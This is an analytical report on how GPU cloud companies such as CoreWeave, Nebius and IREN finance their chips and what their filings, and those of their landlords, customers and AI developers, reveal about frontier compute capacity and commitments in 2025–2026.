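On 10 November CoreWeave said it would not sell more unsecured debt at current yields. It planned to rely mainly on delayed-draw term loans, customer prepayments, supplier financing and its own cash flow. Customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, sometimes for the entire contract value. CoreWeave expected $9 billion from prepayments and deposits over the next three months, more than twice the $4.2 billion it had raised from convertible notes in the third quarter.

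Prepayments carry no interest, but CoreWeave owes the customer either computing or a refund, and it may already have spent the cash on construction. Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI can cancel an order and recover unused prepayments if events outside CoreWeave's control delay it by 30 days. Meta has a similar right, but CoreWeave redacted the length of the delay that triggers it.

CoreWeave also reclassified $1.3 billion of these prepayments out of deferred revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Without that change, deferred revenue would have risen that quarter instead of falling. It moved another $1.9 billion in the third quarter, when some contracts became cancellable. CoreWeave has disclosed no refunds, but deferred revenue alone no longer shows how much customers have paid in advance.

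### Who bears the risk?

AI developers have passed much of the risk of building frontier compute to CoreWeave and its funders. Under a take-or-pay contract, a developer must pay for the compute it reserved even if it needs less than it expected, but it doesn't bear the risk of late delivery and can leave when the contract ends.

CoreWeave bears most of the risk of delays. Its shareholders take losses first, then its unsecured bondholders. DDTL lenders are better protected because they have first claim on each deal's income and equipment. CoreWeave, the parent company, also guarantees all the DDTLs except DDTL 4.0 and part of DDTL 3.0. These guarantees protect the lenders further but increase the risk to unsecured bondholders, because losses on one cluster can reduce the money available to repay the bonds.

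The lenders behind DDTL 4.0 are more exposed to Meta. If Meta stopped paying and CoreWeave could not rent the GPUs to someone else for enough to repay the loan, the lenders could lose money and be unable to collect it from CoreWeave, the parent company. They probably consider this unlikely, because Meta is very creditworthy compared with CoreWeave's other customers.

CoreWeave is also exposed when contracts end. Its long customer contracts last four or five years, while its data centre leases last 12 to 15. The DDTL 5.5 loan also outlasts the customer contracts behind it, which average about three years against a loan term of about five. CoreWeave therefore needs customers for the GPUs in the last two years if their revenue is to repay the loan. It presents this gap as a sign that lenders believe in the long-term value of its GPUs. They may well, but they also charged a percentage point more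 than on DDTL 5.0 and, as The Energy Mag notes, have a guarantee from CoreWeave.

Short contracts can be very profitable while chips are scarce. On the November call, Intrator said they brought in more than $40 million per megawatt a year, compared with $20 million to $25 million for contracts of four or five years. Both figures are far above the roughly $9 million that CoreWeave earned per active megawatt in the third quarter.

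### How long does a GPU stay useful?

In its accounts, CoreWeave spreads the cost of its computing equipment over the six years it assumes the equipment will last, so a $300,000 server adds $50,000 a year to its expenses. The $2.4 billion of depreciation in its 10-K for 2025 is consistent with this, since it had an average of about $15 billion of technology equipment that year, one-sixth of which is $2.5 billion.

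Critics think six years is too long. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large cloud companies were inflating their profits by spreading depreciation over too many years, even though Nvidia's product cycle is two to three years. His argument applies even more strongly to a neocloud such as CoreWeave. An old chip may still work, but customers will pay less for it if a new one does the same job with much less electricity.

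The depreciation period makes a large difference to CoreWeave's results. Annual depreciation on its $20.9 billion of technology equipment at the end of 2025 is about $3.5 billion over six years, $4.2 billion over five and $5.2 billion over four. Moving from six years to five would add about $174 million in expenses a quarter, enough to wipe out most of its operating income in the third quarter of 2026. The effect today would be larger, because CoreWeave has bought much more equipment since.

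CoreWeave answers that customers still want its old chips. Intrator said in August 2026 that the chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, according to Fortune. Management announced further price increases in November.

The price increases are good evidence that a three-year-old GPU was worth a lot in 2026, but weaker evidence of what a six-year-old GPU will be worth in 2030, when the shortage may have ended. CoreWeave itself has little experience with older GPUs. It had only about 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, so at most around 2% of its estimated fleet in September 2026 was more than four years old.

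Most of CoreWeave's lenders don't need its GPUs to hold their value for six years. For fixed-rate loans under DDTL 4.0, CoreWeave bases the interest on an average repayment time of 3.14 years. Lenders therefore expect to get much of their money back in about half the six years over which CoreWeave depreciates the equipment. If GPUs lose their value after four years, the loss would fall mainly on shareholders and unsecured bondholders.

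### Nvidia on several sides of the business

Much of the money from these loans ends up with Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's GPUs and is also a customer and shareholder. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. It requires Nvidia to buy, through April 2032, data centre capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Nvidia could end up paying very little if demand stays strong.

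These arrangements raise the concern that Nvidia is funding demand for its own chips. The filings show that this happens to some extent, since CoreWeave can spend Nvidia's $2 billion investment on Nvidia's products. But that investment is only about 5% of the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave planned to spend in 2026, and lenders, bondholders and customers supplied far more.

Nvidia's agreement to pay for unsold capacity may matter more in a downturn. It could keep some GPUs earning money after other customers leave, which would help CoreWeave repay its loans. It would also make weak demand harder to see, because Nvidia's payments would count as revenue like any other customer's.

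## What have other listed GPU cloud companies disclosed?

Nebius and IREN, the two listed companies most like CoreWeave, have published the value of their large contracts and named Microsoft as a major customer. Nebius has also named Meta. Both have linked Microsoft's order to a particular site. Neither they nor CoreWeave give a full, current account of their GPUs. Several large competitors were still private at the start of 2026.

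### Nebius's contracts with Microsoft and Meta

Nebius, a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq, split from the Russian internet group Yandex in 2024. It earned $575 million of its $582 million in revenue from renting out AI computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026).

Nebius' first very large contract was with Microsoft. *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025), a notice Nebius filed on 8 September 2025, puts the contract's value at about $17.4 billion through 2031, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes extra services. Nebius would supply the capacity from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, in several stages during 2025 and 2026. The notice doesn't give the number or model of the GPUs.

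Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the deal covered more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Microsoft wanted them for its own teams building language models and a consumer assistant. If that is right, Microsoft would itself use the computing power it pays for, whereas CoreWeave's filings leave open whether it does. The chip count is plausible, because Converge Digest's *Nebius inks $17.4B deal with Microsoft for AI infrastructure* gives a planned size of up to 300 MW for the New Jersey site, and 100,000 chips at a little over 2 kW each would need more than 200 MW. At that count, Microsoft would be paying roughly $4 per GPU-hour.

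The contract's full headline value was not guaranteed. Nebius's obligations began only once it confirmed to Microsoft that it had found the extra financing it needed. Microsoft can also cancel any tranche still undelivered after a grace period if Nebius can't offer other capacity.

Nebius disclosed more of the terms in its annual report of 30 April 2026, almost eight months after its deal with Microsoft. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) describes a contract with nine tranches, which Microsoft must pay for whether or not it uses the chips. About $6.96 billion, or 40% of the total, is due upfront, as Nebius meets its deployment milestones. CoreWeave's customers typically prepaid 15% to 25% up to 2024.

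Nebius bills the rest monthly through October 2031. If each tranche runs for five years, the last one was meant to start in October 2026. It will probably be late. Nebius delivered the first tranche in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, but in November 2026 it postponed the later stages in New Jersey to the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), a Russian-language report. Management said the affected customer contracts were still in force. That assurance matters because Microsoft can cancel late tranches, but outsiders can't check it, since the September 2025 notice omits the length of the grace period.

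Like CoreWeave a year earlier, Nebius attributed its delay to capacity in other companies' buildings. But CoreWeave cut its capital spending forecast when its sites were delayed, while Nebius raised its 2026 forecast from $20–25 billion to $27 billion. Estimating new chips from spending would therefore have led to errors in opposite directions for the two companies.

Meta has signed two contracts with Nebius. The first, which Nebius (2025) announced with its third-quarter results, was worth about $3 billion over five years. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, Nebius had delivered all the contracted capacity by early February 2026, three months after the announcement.

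The second is much larger. In Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Meta* (2026), filed on 16 March, Meta orders $12 billion of dedicated GPU clusters, with deliveries from early 2027. It also agrees to buy up to $15 billion of capacity in certain other clusters if Nebius can't sell it to anyone else. According to the attached press release, the dedicated clusters will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of chips. The release describes the sites only as "multiple locations".

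The $27 billion figure often given for Meta's contract with Nebius combines two very different commitments. Meta will get the first $12 billion of capacity if Nebius delivers. It might get none of the other $15 billion, because Nebius intends to sell that capacity to its ordinary cloud customers. Nvidia's agreement to take CoreWeave's unsold capacity works in much the same way.

### What is in Nebius's backlog?

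Nebius reported RPO of about $38.7 billion at the end of September 2026. Its contracts with Microsoft and Meta total $47.4 billion, counting the $15 billion of unsold capacity. Nebius earned only about $2.2 billion from all its customers in the year after it signed the Microsoft deal, so RPO must exclude at least $6.5 billion of the $47.4 billion. The excluded amount is most likely unsold capacity.

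Without it, the Microsoft and Meta contracts total $32.4 billion, which would be at most 84% of RPO (at most 45% for Microsoft and 39% for Meta). The true shares are lower because Nebius has already earned some of the money.

Most of the remainder probably comes from AI startups and other businesses. On a call published by Stock Alarm, management described four contracts signed in the second quarter of 2026, averaging more than $1 billion each. It named two of the customers, the AI developers Reflection and Cohere, and described the other two only as a US AI lab and a US trading firm. So a lab could commit roughly $1 billion to frontier compute without being publicly named.

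New orders are hard to track using remaining performance obligations (RPO). Nebius said customers had signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of the third quarter. But its RPO rose by only $1.2 billion during that quarter, or $2.2 billion after adding back the $1 billion of revenue it earned. Either customers signed most of the $12 billion in the six weeks between the end of the quarter and the announcement, or much of it doesn't count as RPO yet.

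### What Nebius can omit as a foreign company

Nebius files with the SEC as a "foreign private issuer", a status for companies based outside the United States that meet certain tests. It files an annual report on Form 20-F and reports other news on Form 6-K. It doesn't have to file 10-Qs or 8-Ks.

The main difference is in what companies must file between annual reports. A foreign private issuer doesn't have to file certified quarterly accounts, and Nasdaq requires only half-yearly ones. Form 6-K covers material information that the company already publishes at home, gives to its stock exchange or sends to shareholders, so it mostly repeats earlier disclosures. Nebius publishes results every quarter, but these rules don't require it to.

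Nebius also has four months to file its annual report, compared with 60 days for a US company of its size. It filed its report for 2025 on the last day allowed.

The annual report itself discloses almost as much as a 10-K. It contains audited accounts, and Nebius follows US accounting rules, including the requirement to disclose customers that supply 10% or more of revenue. Form 20-F also requires a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

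Although it didn't have to, Nebius incorporated its notice about the $17.4 billion Microsoft contract into two registration statements, including one for selling new shares. This exposes the company to liability under Section 11 if the notice is false. Nebius did not incorporate the accompanying press release. Its notice about the $27 billion Meta contract six months later has no incorporation language, so the Meta figure has weaker legal backing than the Microsoft one.

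Nebius still had its foreign status in the autumn of 2026. Earnings Feed's *Nebius Group N.V*, a list of the company's filings, includes a 6-K from 1 October. That status could still change soon. A company takes the test each year at the end of its second quarter, and if it fails, it moves to US forms at the start of the next financial year, which for Nebius would be January 2027. It fails if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and it has one of three other close ties to the US, such as keeping most of its assets there. Nebius is building in New Jersey, and Nebius (2026) announced in May that it had secured land and up to 1.2 GW of power in Pennsylvania, so it could become hard for the company to keep most of its assets outside the US.

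### How Nebius pays for its chips

Nebius relied at first on shares and convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares. It raised $4.3 billion this way in September 2025 and ended that month with $4.1 billion of long-term debt, according to Converge Digest. Like CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, this debt reveals little about particular clusters. It can also end without repayment if the notes are exchanged for shares. Nebius took a one-off charge of $49.5 million for such exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

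In July 2026 Nebius also borrowed $775 million against GPUs that were already running and the income from their contracts. The loan matures in 2030 and its interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above SOFR (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*). That is close to the 2.25 points on CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan, so Nebius's lenders were probably relying on a customer with very good credit. That customer could be Meta or Microsoft, because by then Nebius had delivered all of Meta's first contract and at least two of Microsoft's tranches.

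Customers provide much of the rest by paying in advance. *Deferred Revenue, Explained* (Sean, 2026) puts Nebius's deferred revenue at $6.0 billion in June 2026, up from about $1.6 billion six months earlier. That was 16% of its RPO, while CoreWeave's deferred revenue of $9.7 billion was 9% of its RPO. Prepayments on the qualifying contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter covered more than 100% of equipment costs, compared with 50% to 60% the quarter before.

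Nebius's interest expense was $112.5 million in the third quarter, or 11% of revenue, compared with 23% at CoreWeave. Prepayments and convertible notes help explain the gap. Convertible notes usually pay low interest because investors can convert them into shares.

### IREN

IREN is an Australian company that used to make its money mining bitcoin. In July 2025 it switched to the forms that US companies such as CoreWeave file: 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks. Insider Monkey's *IREN (IREN) Swaps Bitcoin Rigs For Microsoft’s (MSFT) GPU Contracts* reports that IREN told investors in August 2026 it was giving up mining permanently.

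IREN's contract with Microsoft, announced on 3 November 2025, is worth about $9.7 billion over five years. IREN disclosed that it planned to install Nvidia GB300 chips at its campus in Childress, Texas, in stages through 2026. The chips would go in four buildings, Horizon 1 to 4, with 200 MW of power for computing equipment. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% and can end the contract if IREN misses its delivery dates.

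IREN announced at the same time that it would buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. The customer, chip, site, power and equipment cost are all public, which makes this one of the best-documented clusters in the industry. The contract can also be used to check the estimates for CoreWeave. It brings in $1.94 billion a year, or $9.7 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave earned $9 million to $10 million per active megawatt over the same period.

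At 2.1 kW per chip, 200 MW would be enough for about 95,000 GB200s, or somewhat fewer GB300s, which use more power. The equipment therefore costs at least $61,000 per GPU. This is further evidence that the $45,000 implied by CoreWeave's 2024 spending is too low for Blackwell chips.

IREN has also been unusually specific about its other GPUs. In September 2025 it announced an order for 7,100 B300s, 4,200 B200s and 1,100 of AMD's MI350X chips for about $674 million, an average of about $54,000 each. The order would bring its fleet to around 23,000 GPUs, of which about 1,900 were older Hopper chips. These were plans, and the Microsoft contract has since made them a small part of the total.

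IREN announced a $3.6 billion loan in February 2026, secured on the GPUs and the contract, to pay for the Microsoft cluster. The loan and Microsoft's prepayment of about $1.9 billion together cover roughly 95% of the Dell purchase. IREN also sold about $3.3 billion of convertible notes in the last three months of 2025.

#### Evidence that the first building is running

IREN's AI cloud revenue rose to $200 million in the quarter to September 2026, from $71 million the previous quarter, and made up most of its $228 million total revenue, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) divides the $200 million into $135 million from cloud services and $65 million from leasing, and attributes the increase mainly to the delivery of Horizon 1.

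Under US accounting rules, a contract counts as a lease when the customer controls the use of specific equipment. The $65 million therefore probably came from Microsoft. If the four buildings are equal in size, Microsoft owes about $121 million a quarter for each, so one that started about halfway through the quarter would bring in about $65 million. Lease classification also makes backlogs harder to compare, because the accounting definition of RPO excludes leases.

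IREN reported a backlog of $20.3 billion in September 2026, up 22% from June, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). Microsoft's contract can account for at most 48% of that backlog. IREN put its annual recurring revenue from operating capacity at $1 billion and was aiming for more than $4 billion by January 2027, a target it had previously set for the end of 2026. InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis* attributes the delay to design changes requested by customers and to supplier timing, and says the target could slip to late February.

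All three companies have now told investors about late capacity, and in each case the contracted total kept rising.

### The three companies compared

In the table, "unclear" means that the company may have published the figure somewhere in its longer reports.

| | CoreWeave | Nebius | IREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU count | Partly disclosed: more than 250,000 at the end of 2024 | Unclear: no count in the Microsoft or Meta notices | Partly disclosed: about 23,000 planned in September 2025, with models, before the Microsoft order |
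| Active power | Disclosed: more than 1.7 GW, September 2026 | Partly disclosed: about 170 MW at the end of 2025 | Partly disclosed: 200 MW planned for Microsoft; current total unclear |
| Named customers | Partly disclosed: Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and others | Partly disclosed: Microsoft, Meta, Reflection, Cohere | Partly disclosed: Microsoft |
| Contract value | Disclosed: $132.5 billion backlog, September 2026 | Disclosed: $38.7 billion RPO, September 2026 | Disclosed: $20.3 billion backlog, September 2026 |
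| Largest customer's share | Disclosed: Microsoft, 67% of 2025 revenue | Unclear for revenue; Microsoft is at most 45% of RPO | Unclear for revenue; Microsoft is at most 48% of backlog |
| Debt | Disclosed: $46.9 billion, September 2026 | Disclosed: $4.1 billion of long-term debt, September 2025; latest total unclear | Partly disclosed: $3.6 billion GPU loan and about $3.3 billion of notes; latest total unclear |

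In late 2025 Nebius was planning for 800 MW to 1 GW of connected power by the end of 2026, according to Investing Analyses' unsigned *NBIS earnings review Q4 FY25*. That figure is badly out of date. Nebius's third-quarter revenue suggests that it had much less power than that in use. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* reports $981 million for the quarter, or $3.9 billion annualized. At $9 million to $10 million of annual revenue per megawatt, that would take around 400 MW, enough for about 200,000 Blackwell chips.

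Even this megawatt estimate is probably too high. Nebius said its third-quarter deals were worth more than $25 million per megawatt a year, and it needs fewer megawatts as contracts like those make up more of its revenue.

### Do the same few buyers stand behind these companies?

Microsoft is a major customer of all three companies. It supplied two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and has committed up to $27.1 billion to the other two. Meta has committed up to $14.2 billion to CoreWeave in a single order and $15 billion to Nebius, excluding the unsold capacity. Growth at the three companies can therefore reflect decisions by the same two buyers.

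GPU cloud companies now rely less on the same few large customers. More than half of IREN's backlog comes from customers other than Microsoft, and no customer accounted for more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog at the end of 2025. Nebius has also recently signed large contracts with AI startups. But even some of the smaller customers overlap, such as Cohere, which uses both Nebius and CoreWeave.

Cerebras, which designs AI chips and sells computing on them, reported in its September 2024 prospectus that one customer, the Emirati company G42, supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025. Its chips are not GPUs, so the company doesn't fit well in the table.

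These companies share Microsoft as a customer, so anyone tracking frontier compute can add up their disclosures to get a minimum for how much computing Microsoft has agreed to rent. The actual total is higher because Microsoft also rents from companies that don't file anything.

### Why do GPU counts vary so much?

CoreWeave published a GPU total before its IPO but left it out of the corresponding passage a year later. IREN listed its GPU orders by model. Nebius has described sites by the number of GPUs they could hold, including up to 60,000 at its site in Finland, but gave no GPU count for its two biggest contracts.

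Each company discloses its GPUs differently, partly because accounting rules require disclosure of debt and large customers but not of GPUs. Filing status doesn't explain the differences, since CoreWeave and IREN use the same forms.

But no specific rule requires a company to publish its active power either, and all three constantly cite megawatts. They probably leave out the number of chips because investors want the power figure but can do without the chip count.

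A disclosure by Nscale, a British company that was private at the time, supports this explanation. In October 2025 Nscale announced that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s, with roughly 104,000 in Texas, 52,000 in Norway, 23,000 in Britain and 12,600 in Portugal. No securities regulator asked for this breakdown, and it is more than CoreWeave has published about where a customer's chips are. However, the figures were unaudited plans in a press release, and Nscale had no duty to report later how many chips arrived.

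### The companies that publish nothing comparable

At the start of 2026, Nscale was one of several large GPU cloud companies that were still private. Others were Lambda, Crusoe, Together AI, Fluidstack and Vultr. Lambda and Nscale had both been preparing for a possible listing, so this list can go out of date quickly. (WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs on a much smaller scale, listed on Nasdaq in August 2025.)

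Some of these companies are important to frontier compute. Crusoe developed the campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI. Fluidstack is building data centres for Anthropic under a $50 billion plan. In November 2025, Lambda announced a contract with Microsoft for tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs and described its value only as "multibillion-dollar".

As a private company, it could announce the deal without publishing its revenue, its debt or how much of the capacity it had delivered.

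## What do the filings of landlords, customers and AI developers add?

CoreWeave mostly reports its power and backlog as company-wide totals. Its landlords describe individual buildings, including when each opened, and some large buyers of computing now publish what they owe. Reading these filings together can connect the money to a particular site, but only sometimes identifies the AI developer using the chips.

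An AI developer's filing can also reveal something about suppliers that publish little themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and had to describe its main computing contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments to Nscale and Lambda at up to $86 billion, based on a draft of the company's S-1. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. That is far more detail than Lambda disclosed about its "multibillion-dollar" contract with Microsoft.

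### How matching works

A large cluster usually involves several companies. One owns the building, another owns the GPUs, a customer pays for the computing, and a chip or server maker sold the equipment. Each listed company reports only its own part, so the landlord reports a lease and the customer reports a commitment to pay. Readers can match these filings by looking for details that two companies report separately, such as a dollar amount, a date or the name of a subsidiary.

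For example, Anthropic disclosed that it used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, but didn't name the provider. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out some of its GPUs, reported $5.028 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B". Cape Fear Advisors points out that the two amounts match, and that Bloomberg had already identified Customer B as Anthropic.

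The contract prices are consistent with this. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter. A later agreement will bring the total to about $9.3 billion a quarter once SpaceX delivers everything. A bill of $5.0 billion, between those two amounts, would fit a quarter in which SpaceX had delivered only part of the extra capacity.

Nvidia's accounts are usually less helpful. The company sells many chips to server makers, which sell complete systems to cloud companies, as Dell did to IREN. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue. They may well have been server makers, in which case even their names would not show who ended up with the chips.

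### One site: Ellendale, North Dakota

Applied Digital, a data centre developer, owns the Polaris Forge 1 campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. CoreWeave has leased three AI buildings there with a total of 400 MW of "critical IT load", which is power for computing equipment alone. According to Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* for the year to May 2026, the leases are worth about $11.0 billion over 15 years.

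| Date | Event at Ellendale |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | CoreWeave leases 250 MW in two buildings |
| August 2025 | CoreWeave leases a third building with 150 MW |
| October 2025 | The first building opens with 100 MW |
| March 2026 | CoreWeave moves the two May 2025 leases to a subsidiary |
| June 2026 | Half of the second building opens, adding 75 MW |
| October 2026 | The other half opens, bringing the total to 250 MW |
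| 2027 | Applied Digital expects the third building to be ready |

Most of these dates come from Applied Digital's filings, and the October 2026 date comes from *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online* (Moadel, 2026). When Applied Digital (2025) announced the first two leases, it expected about $7 billion of revenue from them.

The business description in CoreWeave's 10-K gives only totals for its data centres. Ellendale's first building would account for about 12% of the 850 MW that CoreWeave had active at the end of 2025, and up to 100 MW of the 260 MW it added in the last three months that year. The landlord's filings also give earlier notice of new capacity, because CoreWeave signed the first leases about five months before any of the space opened.

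#### Rent and debt

In the quarter to May 2026, when only the first building was open, Applied Digital (2026) earned $44.1 million in base rent from its AI data centres, or about $1.8 million per megawatt a year. CoreWeave earns roughly $9 million to $10 million per active megawatt, so rent at this level would take a little under a fifth of its revenue. Applied Digital's total revenue for the quarter, $258.7 million, is a much worse guide to capacity because more than half of it came from fitting out buildings for tenants.

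CoreWeave and its landlords borrow separately. Applied Digital has notes paying 9.25% that rely on the May 2025 leases, and it sold $1.59 billion of notes at 7% to finance the third building. The $1.59 billion is about $10.6 million per megawatt, compared with about $29 million per megawatt for the GPUs and related equipment that IREN ordered from Dell. CoreWeave's reported debt of $46.9 billion for September 2026 excludes its landlords' borrowing, so it understates the debt that CoreWeave's clusters depend on.

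CoreWeave has guaranteed its subsidiary's rent and provided a $50 million letter of credit for the first building, so it still bears the risk that the leases will outlast its customer contracts.

#### Who uses the chips?

A CoreWeave subsidiary took over the leases on 30 March 2026. Applied Digital (2026) told investors in April that the change was part of a CoreWeave refinancing rated A3, well above the parent company's BB. That refinancing is almost certainly the $8.5 billion DDTL 4.0 loan, which CoreWeave reported one day after the lease change and which Moody's also rated A3.

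Applied Digital says in its description of the campus that the buildings host CoreWeave's operations, but it doesn't name CoreWeave's customer. The name is also missing from the published loan agreement, so the link to Meta rests on Bloomberg's report.

The size of Meta's September 2025 order fits this conclusion. If the order covered exactly these two buildings, from the time each part opened until the order ends in December 2031, the $14.2 billion maximum would come to about $10 million per megawatt a year, very close to what CoreWeave usually earns. But Bloomberg put the contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more, so the loan probably covers equipment at other sites too.

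Meta is therefore probably the customer for the first 250 MW, which could power about 119,000 GB200s. It is probably also the end user, since it isn't mainly a cloud provider and has less reason than Microsoft to rent the chips to someone else. CoreWeave plans to move the third building's lease to a subsidiary too, if that subsidiary gets an investment-grade rating. This suggests that the third building will also serve a very creditworthy customer, but doesn't show which one.

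The tenants in most of Applied Digital's other leases are harder to identify. Hyperscalers have leased 1,010 MW at its other campuses for about $25 billion, but the company describes these tenants only by credit quality in its list of leases. One unnamed hyperscaler accounts for about $20 billion, more than half of Applied Digital's contracted lease revenue.

Some of these companies also own shares in one another. *Applied Digital Corporation Stock (APLD)* (Miller, 2025) reports that CoreWeave disclosed a 5.5% stake in Applied Digital in June 2025, and that Nvidia held shares in both. A change in demand for Nvidia's chips could therefore affect the landlord, the tenant and the chip supplier at once.

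### What do Microsoft and Oracle disclose?

Microsoft has disclosed a named customer's share of its backlog, which CoreWeave's regular totals don't show. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in commercial remaining performance obligations, or roughly $280 billion. The share may have changed considerably since.

Much less is public about what Microsoft rents from neoclouds, because it can report leases and purchase commitments as totals without listing each supplier. In November 2025, Bloomberg put Microsoft's neocloud contracts at about $60 billion, and many of the details came from suppliers such as Nebius and IREN. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents was running late. Nebius postponed its New Jersey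 site soon afterwards, which is consistent with that report, but Microsoft has enough suppliers that others could also be responsible.

Estimates of OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog depend more on press reports. Oracle's RPO rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, which would explain nearly all of the increase. By November 2025 Oracle's RPO was $523 billion, so the OpenAI contract could have made up as much as 57% of it.

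A customer's filing can sometimes be used to estimate its share of a cloud company's backlog when the cloud company doesn't report it. Anthropic disclosed that it must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion through April 2036. Sean calculates that this equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon's cloud business reported for September 2026. The estimate is rough because the contract began in May, so Amazon had probably earned some of the money by September.

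### Counting the same chips more than once

OpenAI has agreed to pay Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave a total of about $600 billion directly. Adding these commitments is reasonable because OpenAI owes each one separately, though the figures come from different dates. Adding the suppliers' whole backlogs risks counting the same computing twice, because one supplier may be reselling computing that it rents from another.

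Suppose a landlord leases a 100 MW building to a neocloud, which fills it with GPUs and rents them to a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler sells the computing power to an AI developer. The prices below are hypothetical, but the first two are close to actual prices at Ellendale and CoreWeave.

| Seller | Price per megawatt a year | Length of contract | Contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | $1.8 million | 15 years | $2.7 billion |
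| Neocloud | $10 million | 5 years | $5 billion |
| Hyperscaler | $12 million | 5 years | $6 billion |

The three companies together report $13.7 billion of contracted revenue for a single cluster, which the developer pays $6 billion to use. Adding the neocloud's and hyperscaler's backlogs and converting them at $10 million per megawatt per year would give 220 MW, more than twice the real capacity. Including the landlord's rent would raise the estimate to 274 MW. The developer might also report the $6 billion as a commitment, which would make a fourth entry for the same chips.

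Power figures have the same problem. Ellendale had 175 MW open at the end of September 2026, and CoreWeave presumably included at least some of it in its 1.7 GW of active power. A national estimate that added Applied Digital's megawatts to CoreWeave's would count that power twice.

The best way to avoid counting the same chip twice is to use figures from only one type of company. A total based on GPU owners includes each chip once, but only if every owner publishes figures. A total based on what AI developers buy better shows who controls frontier compute, but it leaves out developers that publish nothing.

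The overlap matters more for neoclouds than for hyperscalers. Even if Microsoft resold all the capacity in its roughly $60 billion of neocloud contracts, those resales would make up only around a tenth of its $625 billion backlog. But Microsoft could account for up to 45% of Nebius's RPO and 48% of IREN's backlog. If Microsoft uses the Nebius chips for its own models, as Bloomberg reported it planned to, those chips appear only in Nebius's backlog, so there is no overlap to subtract.

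### What have AI developers themselves filed?

By December 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic had gone public, but OpenAI had not. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), but the public couldn't read its S-1 until 26 October.

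SpaceX's S-1 was unusually helpful because it linked a developer to specific clusters. According to inter.capital, an investor's blog, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use its Colossus and Colossus II clusters. SpaceX owns the GPUs and rents them directly to Anthropic, with no unnamed customer in between as there is at Ellendale.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that by October Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, compared with up to $45 billion in May. Anthropic's S-1 also covers its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

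| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
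| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period |

Some of these amounts are firmer than others. The initial periods of the SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic might never pay most of the $120.5 billion. The Google and Amazon minimums are much harder to avoid.

Anthropic's total commitments reached $900.9 billion in its 10 November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and supporting infrastructure, but only about half falls before the end of 2030. In an amendment eight days earlier, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion depended on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, or could be terminated. Almost none of that was due before October 2027. The near-term commitments are therefore better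 evidence of future compute than the total, though suppliers could still deliver late.

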